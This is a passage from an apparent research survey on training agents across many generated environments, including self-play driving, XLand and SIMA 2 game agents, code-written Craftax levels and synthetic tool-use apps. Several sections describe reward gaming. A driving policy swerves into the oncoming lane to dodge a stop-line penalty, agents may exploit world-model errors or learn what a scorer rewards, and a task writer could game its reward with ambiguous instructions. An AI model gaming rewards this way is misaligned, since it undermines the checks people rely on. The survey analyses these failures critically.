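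In the team's own simulator, with 50 cautious copies on the road and no noise in the vehicles' movements, the policy drove over 3 million km between incidents. The Waymax scenes are each under 100 metres long and total less than 4,410 km, so the five avoidable collisions there amount to more than one per 900 km. The Waymax scenes may be harder than average driving, but the gap is so large that the 3 million km figure can't be used to judge how safe the policy is among other kinds of driver.

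The outside tests were not completely new to the policy either. GIGAFLOW's training maps are variants of CARLA's, so the CARLA benchmark tested the policy more on new traffic and hazards than on new roads. The team also used the benchmarks to compare design choices, which may have favoured designs that do well on those benchmarks.

### Habits that only the copies share

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use their policy in a real car. The policy they studied most closely scored between 17 and 29 on the three sets of CARLA routes. Its network was about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and it trained on 57 years of driving experience instead of 9,500, none of it on CARLA's maps. Its low scores don't contradict the Apple results, but its failures show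 the kinds of problems an outside test can reveal.

The Tartu simulator penalised a car for crossing a stop line while the light was red. The line covered only the lane that entered the junction, so the policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around it. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed in CARLA. Their own simulator would not have penalised it, even on newly generated levels. Most of the other violations occurred because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

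The researchers also staged 63 encounters in which one copy approached from a main road and another from a side road with a stop line. The copies never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, which a human driver in its position would not expect to do. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one encounter. The reward had no term for yielding, and the copies had learned to avoid each other in a way that barely depended on the lines.

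Moving between simulators also required randomised physics, as it did for the robot hand. Early versions made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The researchers fixed this during training by multiplying each car's steering and acceleration by hidden random factors between 0.9 and 1.1.

### Adding human driving and richer traffic

A reward for arriving safely can't determine which side of the road to drive on or who goes first, since many conventions work if everyone follows them. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, and addresses it by rewarding actions that are likely under a large model of human driving.

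Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving such a method needs. They first trained a small network to imitate recorded drivers, then trained a policy by self-play to minimise

PPO loss + λ · D(imitator, policy),

where D measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the imitator's in the situations the policy meets, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The reward was only 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for crashing or leaving the road.

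In tests, the policies drove among replayed human traffic in 10,000 held-out scenes. The policy trained by self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, and adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 0.7%. An imitation-based method caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, even with 52 days of recordings. However, with the 30 minutes of human data, the self-play policy left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%. The self-play baseline also lacked GIGAFLOW's more detailed reward, so we can't tell how much the human data would have helped a policy trained with that reward.

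GIGAFLOW's world also leaves out much of what drivers meet. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) object that it uses only synthetic maps, has no roadworks, crashed cars or jaywalkers, and applies one model of motion to everything from pedestrians to trucks. Their simulator uses real road maps from driving datasets and adds scripted road users to the self-play traffic to create these hazards. They report the best results so far on both nuPlan's standard scenes and InterPlan, a set of rare and difficult ones. Because the simulator's maps include nuPlan's cities, its nuPlan score is weaker evidence than GIGAFLOW's of how well a driver handles unfamiliar roads.

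### From scene descriptions to cameras

GIGAFLOW's policy receives a list of objects, which a real car would have to work out from its sensors. Learning from realistic images over billions of steps would take too much compute, so researchers have looked for ways to add vision with less. Rowe and colleagues trained a camera-based policy to imitate a self-play teacher that receives such a list. The camera policy learned from simple drawings of boxes and lanes, and they then adapted its vision to real images.

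On HUGSIM, which reconstructs real scenes, the camera policy scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, it scored 21.6, compared with 32.5, because it tended to yield and get stuck. The teacher can also react to cars that the cameras cannot see, which the camera policy cannot learn to do.

In *ARGUS*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by running self-play on simple drawings of the camera view. They then froze the part of the network that drives and trained a new vision component to produce the same internal description from a realistic image that the old one produced from a drawing of the same scene. This training needed only 25 hours of camera views reconstructed from recorded drives. On one track of AlpaSim, another simulator built from recorded drives, the camera policy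 scored 84.2, compared with 78.4 for the best planner trained by imitation. It kept 95% of its score with drawings, whereas a policy trained on lists of objects kept only 66% of its score after the same conversion.

Self-play alone did less well on that track. Before the switch to realistic images, the policy scored 61.1, partly because AlpaSim's replayed cars do not slow down for other cars and can hit a cautious driver from behind. Brief extra training, mostly among recorded traffic, raised the score to 89.3 but lowered the HUGSIM score from 75.7 to 71.2. Some of the gain may therefore come from adapting to cars that do not brake for others, which would be of little use on a real road.

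Neither camera study tested its policy in a real car, but companies have begun to use self-play in commercial development. According to PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the company trains its self-driving truck system among self-play traffic and makes that traffic harder to handle, for example by telling 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at once. A separate safety layer checks the system's planned paths for collisions before the truck follows one. PlusAI claims that the system's safety is moving beyond human capability, but gives no road measurements to support this.

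## Agents trained across many 3D game worlds

DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, has trained agents on tasks that vary in their goals as well as their surroundings. In a driving simulator, by contrast, the roads and traffic vary but the goal is always to drive somewhere. DeepMind's 2021 and 2023 agents learned from scratch in computer-generated worlds. SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, starts from a pretrained language model and plays commercial video games.

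### XLand: generated worlds and goals

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in XLand, a simulator of small 3D playgrounds with ramps, platforms and loose objects. A level in XLand has three parts:

- **A world.** The program fits terrain tiles together, then places the players and the objects, which come in three colours and four shapes.
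- **A goal for each player.** The program joins simple relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding" with "and", "or" and "not". A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is to stay out of sight.
- **Other players.** Other agents control up to two more players, who pursue goals of their own.

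The agent receives a first-person view of the world and its own goal, but not the other players' goals. It earns a point for every step on which it meets its goal. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

Many of these levels are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from. So before using a level for training, the program has the agent and a policy that acts at random attempt it ten times each. It accepts the level only if the agent rarely scores high but usually beats the random policy by some margin, and the random policy scores badly. For example, it might reject a level if the agent ever scores above 450, if any of the agent's ten attempts fails to beat the random policy by 2 points, or if the random policy averages 5 or more.

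These thresholds changed during training. The team trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and regularly replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, slightly altering the copies' thresholds. It trained five generations this way, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous generation.

Like learnability sampling, the filter doesn't need an estimate of regret. Removing it cut performance by about 65% at the 10th percentile of levels, where the agent does worse than on about 90% of the others.

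The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the held-out levels, and the team found that the rest were impossible even for a human. This result is easy to achieve because it takes only one rewarded step out of 900. The agent's score on 42 levels that the team designed by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, is more informative. It averaged 585 points on these, which is at least 65% of the best possible score.

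Some of the hand-designed levels contained situations that the generator never produces. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it. It threw objects around until a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up. This was a single recorded run, and Stooke and colleagues accept that the agent may simply have learned to disturb its surroundings when it has no better option.

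### AdA: discovering hidden rules in a few attempts

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules to XLand that change what objects do. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. The program can hide some or all of the rules, so the agent has to experiment to find out which objects combine.

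No policy can solve such a level reliably on the first attempt. The agent, called AdA (Adaptive Agent), therefore gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds on the same level, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between trials. In training, AdA had one to six trials per level. In testing, its network weights stayed fixed, so any improvement between trials came from memory, as it did with the robot hand.

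The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out levels from the same generator, and its score improved with more trials on over 80% of them. On 30 hand-designed levels, AdA's median score rose about as steeply over the trials as that of human players. The human players complained of lag, so the test is better evidence of how quickly each adapts than of which plays better. People also solved a few levels that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand.

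Bauer and colleagues then changed one part of their method at a time. They trained most versions only once because they had seen little variation between runs.

**Curriculum.** They compared uniform sampling with two ways of choosing levels. One was a filter like the 2021 one, but with a policy that does nothing instead of a random policy. The other was robust prioritised level replay, which estimated regret from the last trial only, to find levels that remained hard after the agent had had time to adapt. Both did far better than uniform sampling, even with the same amount of computation, and replay did best. In small random mazes, by contrast, a curriculum had added little to average success. XLand's levels vary much more in difficulty, so uniform sampling probably wastes more of the agent's practice there.

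**Number of levels.** Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion levels did better than those trained on a pool of 200 million, especially on levels they found hard. These counts overstate the variety, because the smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games (sets of goals and rules), and the larger one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. This may explain why 200 million levels were too few when 16,000 were enough in CoinRun. AdA's 100 billion training steps allowed at most 1.3 billion attempts, so it could have practised on no more than about one in twenty of the levels in the larger pool.

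Larger networks scored higher, especially when they had several trials, and they gained more from the larger pool. But when both learned from scratch, a network with 265 million parameters in its main component did worse than one with 23 million. It did better only when it spent its first 4 billion steps partly imitating a smaller trained agent. When the team accounted for the computation each network used, the largest was not always the best choice.

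AdA was trained only in XLand, and its tests used the same objects, controls and physics as the training levels. An agent that learns a new combination of coloured shapes has shown much less ability to generalise than one that copes with a game it has never seen.

### SIMA 2 and commercial games

*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that faces this harder test. It plays through the same interface as a person. It receives video of the screen and an instruction such as "Gather wood", and responds with key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning and talk to the user.

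SIMA 2 trained in three research environments and seven commercial games: Valheim, Space Engineers, Satisfactory, Wobbly Life, No Man's Sky, Hydroneer and Goat Simulator 3. Training began with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model that also understands images, and had two stages:

1. The model learned to imitate recordings of people playing, paired with instructions. The team mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that the model would keep its general abilities, and added a small set of recordings for which a larger Gemini model had written reasoning and dialogue.
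2. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks with a saved starting point, an instruction and a way to verify success.

The team compared SIMA 2 with SIMA 1, its 2024 predecessor, and with people who had played the games before. All three started from saved points that were not in the training data. In the training games, SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks, SIMA 1 completed 31% and humans completed 71%, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). People often failed because of equipment delays or because they had to meet the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds. They did better without the limits. SIMA 2 was still noticeably weaker than people at combat and at gathering resources.

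None of this training included ASKA, a Viking survival game that first became available in June 2024, or MineDojo, a set of Minecraft tasks of which the team used 50. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's in both. In MineDojo, SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 types of task at least once, while SIMA 1 completed only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider.

People who had never played the games succeeded on their first attempt in about 32% of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 MineDojo tasks. Bolton and colleagues think SIMA 2 is approaching this level, but they warn against a direct comparison. People tended to run out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly. People also learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks, so the team counted only their first attempts.

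The team also reports that SIMA 2 has trouble with long tasks that need many steps, with precise control, and with understanding complicated scenes. Its memory covers only a short stretch of play, because a longer memory would slow its responses. Training weakened some of Gemini's other abilities, though the team calls the losses modest. SIMA 2's scores were 8% lower than the original model's on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test.

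### Varied games or a pretrained model?

The experiments show that SIMA 2 succeeds in unfamiliar games partly because its training games were varied and partly because of what Gemini had already learned from text, images and video. They can't show how much each contributes.

With careful prompting but no training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Most of SIMA 2's success in those environments therefore comes from training on gameplay. These results don't show whether it needed to train on all ten, because an agent trained on Valheim alone might also have become good at Valheim.

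Some of SIMA 2's abilities almost certainly come from Gemini. It follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data was in English, and it interprets an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. The internet also has a great deal of material about Minecraft, which the team chose partly to see how far SIMA 2 could draw on Gemini's knowledge. ASKA is a better test of what SIMA 2 learned from its training games because it is so recent, though Gemini may have seen some material about it too.

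The comparison with SIMA 1 does not isolate the effect of SIMA 2's large language model. SIMA 1 also trained on varied games but had no such model, and it did poorly in both new games. But SIMA 2 also had an additional training game, written reasoning and a stage of reinforcement learning, any of which could account for part of the difference.

SIMA 2 is weak evidence that variety in the training games improves performance in new ones, because Bolton and colleagues don't report a comparison of models trained on different numbers of games. A cleaner experiment would train the same Gemini model on one game, on three and on all ten, with the same total hours of play, and test each version on ASKA. The CoinRun experiment varied the number of training levels in a similar way.

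### Practice without human demonstrations

SIMA 2 can also keep learning in a new game without recordings of human players. Gemini takes over two jobs that people or hand-written programs did before:

1. One Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the game and proposes a task that the agent could probably achieve from where it is.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
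4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle starts again.

The team can use the task setter as a curriculum by giving it the agent's recent results and instructing it to focus on the skills the agent is weak at. The scoring model is needed because commercial games rarely provide access to their internal state. The team adjusted the scoring model's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

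In ASKA, the team first used a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice it succeeded at all of them, and it scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game. But the same model scored both the practice and the test, so part of the gain may come from learning what that model rewards.

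A second experiment is less open to this objection because it measured progress by ASKA's own sequence of things to build. The task setter chose what SIMA 2 practised, emphasising the skills needed to advance in the game. The researchers then gave the agent instructions themselves and recorded how far it got through the sequence. It got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. ASKA was no longer a held-out game by then, so the result concerns learning a new game efficiently, not zero-shot performance.

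### Levels from a world model

The same cycle can run in worlds generated by a neural network rather than programmed by hand. Genie 3, another Google DeepMind system, is a world model, a network that has learned to predict how a scene changes in response to actions. It generates a scene from a text description or an image while a player explores it with a keyboard and mouse, so each description can serve as a new level.

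Bolton and colleagues had SIMA 2 practise in photorealistic towns, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. They then tested it in natural landscapes, for example by asking it to find a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the town tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the landscape tasks. The landscapes looked quite different from the towns, but Genie 3 generated both, and Gemini scored the agent's performance throughout. The test therefore resembles one on new levels from a familiar generator. The team describes the work as preliminary.

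A world model may also be wrong about what an action does, and an agent that trains inside it can learn to exploit the error. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) proposes a standard test that could expose this. Researchers adapt a world model to recordings from a conventional simulator, train a policy inside the world model, and then test the policy in the original simulator. A policy that relied on the world model's mistakes should do badly there. The benchmark tests transfer to physical robots separately.

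*World-Gymnast* (2026) applies the idea to robot arms. It uses reinforcement learning inside a learned world model to improve policies for tasks such as moving a pot into a drying rack. Training can start from an image of a scene new to the policy, without an expert demonstration or a simulator built for that scene.

### Levels written as code

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that world models and hand-written generators complement each other, because world models can produce a great variety of new worlds, while generators provide structure and a way to check results. A third approach is to have a language model write the generators.

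*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, from a team at Imperial College London, presents DiCode, a method for generating training levels in Craftax. Craftax is a survival game played on a grid of tiles, in which a player has to gather materials, make tools and armour, and descend through increasingly dangerous floors. DiCode uses the open-weight language model Qwen3-235B to write short programs that change the game. A program can set the terrain, the player's starting equipment, the strength of the monsters and the goal, and it produces a new layout in every episode.

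DiCode bases each new program on an existing one that the agent solves at least half the time and that has no successor the agent can manage, favouring programs with high learnability. The language model receives a description of the chosen program and the agent's success rates, then writes a variation. One early program gave the agent workstations and extra materials to help it make iron armour. When the agent became good at this, the language model removed the help and added to the goal. The agent spent a fifth of its training on the ordinary game and the rest on these programs.

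The agent also received a large bonus for reaching each program's goal. Without this bonus, it tended to ignore the goal and collect the game's easier rewards, which made it impossible to tell whether a program was too hard.

The team compared DiCode with ordinary training, domain randomisation, prioritised level replay and learnability sampling. They trained agents with each method for 2 billion steps using the same learning algorithm, then tested them on 1,024 new worlds from the ordinary game.

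| Training | Mean return |
|---|---|
| DiCode | 48.55 |
| Existing program picked at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Language model chooses only the goal | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training, the best of the other methods | 41.59 |
| Language model gets no information about the agent | 41.12 |

*Results on held-out Craftax worlds, from* Dreaming in Code*. DiCode's figure averages eight runs, and those for its variants average five.*

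None of the three methods that work with the game's own levels beat ordinary training. They could control only the random seed, which changes the terrain but not what the agent must do to progress. DiCode could also make a fight easier. Its agents defeated two late enemies, the gnome warrior in 15% of episodes and the gnome archer in 11%, while agents trained by the other methods never defeated either. DiCode's agents also made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best other method.

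Most of the advantage disappeared in the variant where the language model could choose goals but not change the world, and all of it disappeared in the variant where the model had no information about the agent. Picking the existing program at random instead of by learnability reduced the average return only slightly, but success against the two gnomes fell below 1%, so learnability mattered mainly for the last and hardest skills.

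DiCode took about 32 hours to complete its 2 billion steps, compared with 9 for ordinary training, mostly because the computer had to compile each new program and run many different ones together. It also needed four more graphics processors for the language model. The comparison gave both methods the same number of steps, so it doesn't show how well ordinary training would do with 32 hours. A new game would also require a new interface for the language model to program against. Because every program runs on Craftax's engine, the rules stay consistent, but the language model cannot add mechanics the engine lacks.

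## Language-model agents trained on synthetic software tools

Many language-model agents act by calling software tools, whereas SIMA 2 acts through a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. A tool is a function, such as one that searches a shop's catalogue or places an order. Each call returns data, and some calls also change stored records, so the agent has to keep track of what it has done.

Practice on real accounts would be slow and risky, so researchers have language models write imitation apps for the agent to use. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) describe SynthAPI, Apple's system for doing this, in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. Each app is an environment, and each level pairs one task with one starting database.

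### How a model writes an app and its tasks

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes everything in SynthAPI. It makes an app in three steps:

1. It writes a name, a short description and a long list of things a user could do, such as returning an item or applying a promo code.
2. It designs a database by defining the kinds of record the app needs. A shopping app needs products, users, addresses, carts and orders, among others.
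3. It writes the Python functions that read and change those records. These functions are the agent's tools.

It then makes tasks for the app:

1. A program picks a few of the things a user can do, and the model writes a short instruction that involves them, such as "buy a red mug".
2. The model writes a checker, a function that inspects the database when the agent has finished and returns a pass or a fail.
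3. The model fills the starting database with the records the task requires, such as a red mug and the user's account. It can then add batches of distractors, such as similar products.
4. The model writes a reference solution, a program that completes the task with the same tools. This program can use identifiers straight from the database, which the agent would have to look up.
5. The system runs the checker on the untouched database and again after the reference solution has run. It keeps the task only if the checker returns a fail the first time and a pass the second.

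The last step removes tasks that are already complete at the start, tasks that the reference solution can't complete, and checkers that reject the reference solution.

A typical app has 144 tools, too many to describe to the agent in advance, so the agent looks up the available apps, tools and documentation as it works. It acts by writing short Python programs. It has 32 steps to finish the task and must declare when it is done.

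The full collection has 64 apps in eight categories, with 10,472 tools and 458,752 tasks. The team trained 849 models on different mixes of these tasks, starting from Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempted each task up to four times, and the team dropped any task it failed all four times. The smaller models learned to imitate GLM-5.2's first successful run on each remaining task. The team used imitation because reinforcement learning on so many mixes would have cost too much.

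### When more apps help

The CoinRun experiment varied only the number of levels, but SynthAPI let the team vary four quantities separately:

- A, the number of apps
- T, the number of instructions per app
- S, the number of starting databases per instruction
- D, the number of batches of data in each database, counting the essential records as the first batch.

The number of tasks is A × T × S. Raising D makes the tasks harder without adding to their number.

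The team tested each model on AppWorld, another group's benchmark with 9 apps and 457 tools, and on four SynthAPI apps held out of training. They combined the results into a score that is 0 for the untrained model and 1 for the best result any model in the study achieved.

The best number of apps depended on the number of tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. Szot and colleagues suggest that when there are few tasks, the agent learns more by practising repeatedly with the same tools. With 8 apps, however, performance levelled off at a lower score.

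This was not because the tasks had used up everything the apps could do. Even with 1,024 tasks per app, they used only 51% of a typical app's tools. The same trend appeared at the other model sizes and in a smaller check on tasks from a different system. In that check, using 32 apps generally gave worse results than using 8 or 16 with up to 512 tasks, but better results than using 16 with 1,024.

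Extra databases also became more useful as the budget grew. One database per instruction was best up to about 512 tasks, two from there to 4,096, and four beyond that. Distractor data helped most at large budgets too.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* separates adding tasks from adding environments, and treats a new starting state as a new task. The SynthAPI results suggest also separating new starting states from new instructions, although each adds one task. At large budgets, giving an existing instruction another database helped more than writing a new instruction.

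### A law that includes the mix

The team summarised these results in a formula for the predicted score:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ · log₂(A · S · D)) · σ(b₀ + b₁ · log₂ T)^ν

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and any letters not defined above are constants fitted separately for each model size. The first factor is a ceiling, which rises with the number of apps, databases and batches of data. The second is the share of that ceiling the agent reaches, which rises with the number of instructions per app.

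To test the formula, the team held out the quarter of runs that used the most computation and fitted the constants to the rest. On the held-out runs, some of which used 16 times as much computation as any run in the fit, the formula's average error was 0.0285 on the scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.1706 for a similar formula that used only the total number of tasks.

The second formula is a weak baseline because it predicts the same result for every mix of a given size, and the team deliberately varied the mix. The comparison is good evidence that the mix matters, but weaker evidence that this particular formula is the right one. The exponent ν ranges from 0.05 for the largest model to 20 for the smallest, so the constants have no obvious meaning of their own. Because each model size has its own constants, the formula also can't predict results for a new size.

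### Two ways to spend 32,768 tasks

The team then compared two mixes with the same number of tasks. The narrow mix had 32 apps, 1,024 instructions per app and one database per instruction. The broad mix had 64 apps, 128 instructions per app and four databases per instruction.

For the 9-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts a score of 0.75 with the narrow mix, which is 98% of that mix's ceiling of 0.76. The broad mix has fewer instructions per app, so the agent should reach only 93% of the ceiling. But the ceiling is higher, at 0.89, which gives a predicted score of 0.83.

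AppWorld has two test sets, a normal one with 168 tasks and a challenge set with 417.

| Model size (parameters) | Test set | Untrained | Narrow mix (32 × 1,024 × 1) | Broad mix (64 × 128 × 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Challenge | 14.7% | 38.4% | 45.0% |
| 9 billion | Challenge | 26.4% | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| 27 billion | Challenge | 61.5% | 73.8% | 74.1% |
| 4 billion | Normal | 47.5% | 39.3% | 47.0% |
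| 9 billion | Normal | 45.4% | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| 27 billion | Normal | 81.8% | 78.6% | 81.0% |

*Share of AppWorld tasks completed, from Szot and colleagues.*

The broad mix did better in every row, but its lead on the challenge set shrank from 6.6 points for the smallest model to 0.3 for the largest, or about one of the 417 tasks. On the normal set, neither mix improved the scores of the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models over their untrained versions. Both mixes also lowered the largest model's score on ASTRA-Bench, another test of tool use. Imitating GLM-5.2 on this many tasks apparently weakened skills that some models already had.

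The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of apps and databases, because the broad mix also had more distractor data (four batches instead of two). If both mixes had two batches, the formula would predict 0.75 for the narrow mix and 0.81 for the broad one, so most of the predicted advantage would remain. The team did not report training on two mixes matched in this way.

Quantity still mattered a great deal. After four passes through the whole collection, which is 14 times as large, the three models completed 66.4%, 77.0% and 81.5% of the challenge set. Each SynthAPI task uses only one app, while AppWorld tasks can require several, so some of what the agents learned carried over to a harder kind of task.

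But a large dataset isn't always enough. Nemotron-Agentic contains 335,000 tool-use conversations in which a language model made up the tools' responses. In the same study, models trained on it did worse than untrained ones in five of eight comparisons.

### Breadth in reinforcement learning

SynthAPI trained its agents only on another model's successes. The agents never acted on their own during training, so they could not learn from their own mistakes, and the study can't show whether the same mixes would be best for reinforcement learning. The study also didn't compare different orders of the same tasks.

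The cleanest evidence on breadth in reinforcement learning comes from reasoning problems. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 small environments by hand, each generating unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. They trained each of four language models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, using the same set-up each time, and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better when trained on more environments. Since even one environment never runs out of problems, the gain must have come from the variety.

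The evidence from software tools points the same way but is less clear. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to build 1,978 environments around data gathered from the web. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from zero to 1,978, with the steepest gains between 10 and 500. However, 18.4% is the original model's score, so part of the rise comes from training itself, regardless of the number of environments.

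*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer environments. Its agents first learned to imitate 1,622 example conversations and then trained with reinforcement learning on 953 more, across 85 environments. Scores on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling, rose when the team increased the number of environments from 50 to 75, and again from 75 to 85. The second gain was smaller, which the team interprets as diminishing returns, but the second step also added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

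The same study shows what reinforcement learning adds to imitation. The table gives results for the version with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | BFCL multi-turn score |
|---|---|
| None | 33.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4% |
| Imitation only | 44.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.5% |

*Results for Qwen3-4B, from Xu and colleagues.*

Reinforcement learning improved the agent with or without imitation first, but combining the two worked best. The gains were less reliable without imitation. On τ²-Bench, which tests agents in conversations with simulated customers, reinforcement learning alone lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 32.3% to 29.1%.

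The number of environments is a poor guide to agent performance when different teams built them. Xu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent had a higher average score across four benchmarks than agents from two other projects with 191 and 526 environments.

### Matching difficulty to the agent

A reinforcement-learning agent needs tasks it can sometimes solve. In this section, all the reinforcement-learning studies of tool use that adjust task difficulty use GRPO or a closely related method. In GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none scores above the average, and the agent learns nothing from the task.

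If an agent attempts each task eight times and succeeds half the time, more than 99% of these groups of eight will contain both successes and failures. At a 95% success rate, only about a third will, and at 99%, only about one in thirteen. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *GenEnv* that, under simplifying assumptions, the strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This expression is the learnability score from the maze research.

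GenEnv turns the score into a reward for a second language model, which writes the tasks. The agent attempts a batch of variations on a task, and the task writer receives

reward = exp(−β(p − 0.5)²),

where p is the agent's success rate on the batch and β sets how quickly the reward falls as p moves away from one half. The task writer then trains on its own output, with more weight on the tasks that earned more. At the start of training, the agent succeeded on about 14% of the tasks. The rate then settled between 40% and 60%, while the answers the tasks required grew about 50% longer.

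To isolate the effect of matching difficulty, Guo and colleagues compared GenEnv with a version whose task writer kept producing new tasks but was never trained. GenEnv scored 12.3% higher. On BFCL validation tasks, it scored 0.458, compared with 0.438 for an agent trained on a fixed set of 3.3 times as many synthetic examples from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the BFCL test scored each turn of a conversation separately, so these results reflect an agent's ability to choose the right next call more than its ability to carry out a long task.

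Like learnability, the reward can favour tasks on which the agent can only guess, such as the T-shaped mazes. A task writer could earn the maximum reward by writing instructions with two possible readings.

RLVE uses a simpler rule, based on numbered difficulty levels in each environment. Training starts at the easiest level, and the program adds a harder one whenever the agent gets at least 90% of problems right at the current top level. It drops the easiest levels once the range grows too wide. Zeng and colleagues compared this moving range with fixed ones. The agent mastered a narrow, easy range and then stopped learning, while in a very wide range most problems were too easy or too hard to be useful.

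In joint training on 256 environments, the top level reached after 400 training steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments. Using a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave consistently worse results than the adaptive rule, even though it covered all of these levels. The fixed range also included many levels that the adaptive agents never reached, so the adaptive rule may have done better because it avoided wasted practice, regardless of whether the order of levels mattered.

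*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to tool use. A language model with 8 billion parameters simulates the user, generates the tools' responses and scores the result. One number from 1 to 100 controls how many tools the agent has, how vague the user is and how strict the scoring is. The number rises by 3 when the agent's average reward is above one threshold and falls by 3 when the reward is below another, much as automatic domain randomisation widened and narrowed the ranges for OpenAI's robot hand. To keep tasks of equal difficulty from looking alike, the program also draws some features at random within the current limits for about half the tasks.

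Dong and colleagues choose tasks by the kind of mistake the agent makes:

1. They test the agent on new tasks in a sample of environments from every category.
2. A language model reads the records of failed attempts, lists the environments where the agent is weak and describes what it gets wrong.
3. The system writes new tasks that target those weaknesses, and the agent trains on them.

Two rounds of this raised their 14-billion-parameter agent's BFCL score from 52.4% to 55.8%, and its score on a set of database tasks from 29.5% to 38.1%. An agent from another project also improved, from 47.6% to 50.0% on BFCL and from 9.5% to 15.1% on the database tasks. In both cases, most of the gain came in the first round. But the study has no comparison with agents given the same amount of extra training on untargeted tasks, so the diagnosis may account for only part of the improvement.

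Difficulty also depends on how tasks are filtered. Many systems have a model propose tasks and keep only those it can solve immediately, which favours easy ones. SynthAPI drops tasks that GLM-5.2 fails four times, which introduces a milder form of this bias. *GRADUS* (Ping, Yang et al., 2026) avoids it by first extracting an environment's rules, such as an airline's conditions for a refund, and then combining them into steadily harder tasks. Training on these tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-Bench from 59% to 89% when Claude Opus 4.5 proposed the tasks, and to 76% when a weaker open-weight model did. Because the tasks are built from the rules of a given environment, these gains are only weak evidence of how the agent would handle unfamiliar tools.

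### When the checker is wrong

All these methods rely on a checker to decide whether the agent succeeded. The checker can err by accepting a wrong solution (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative).

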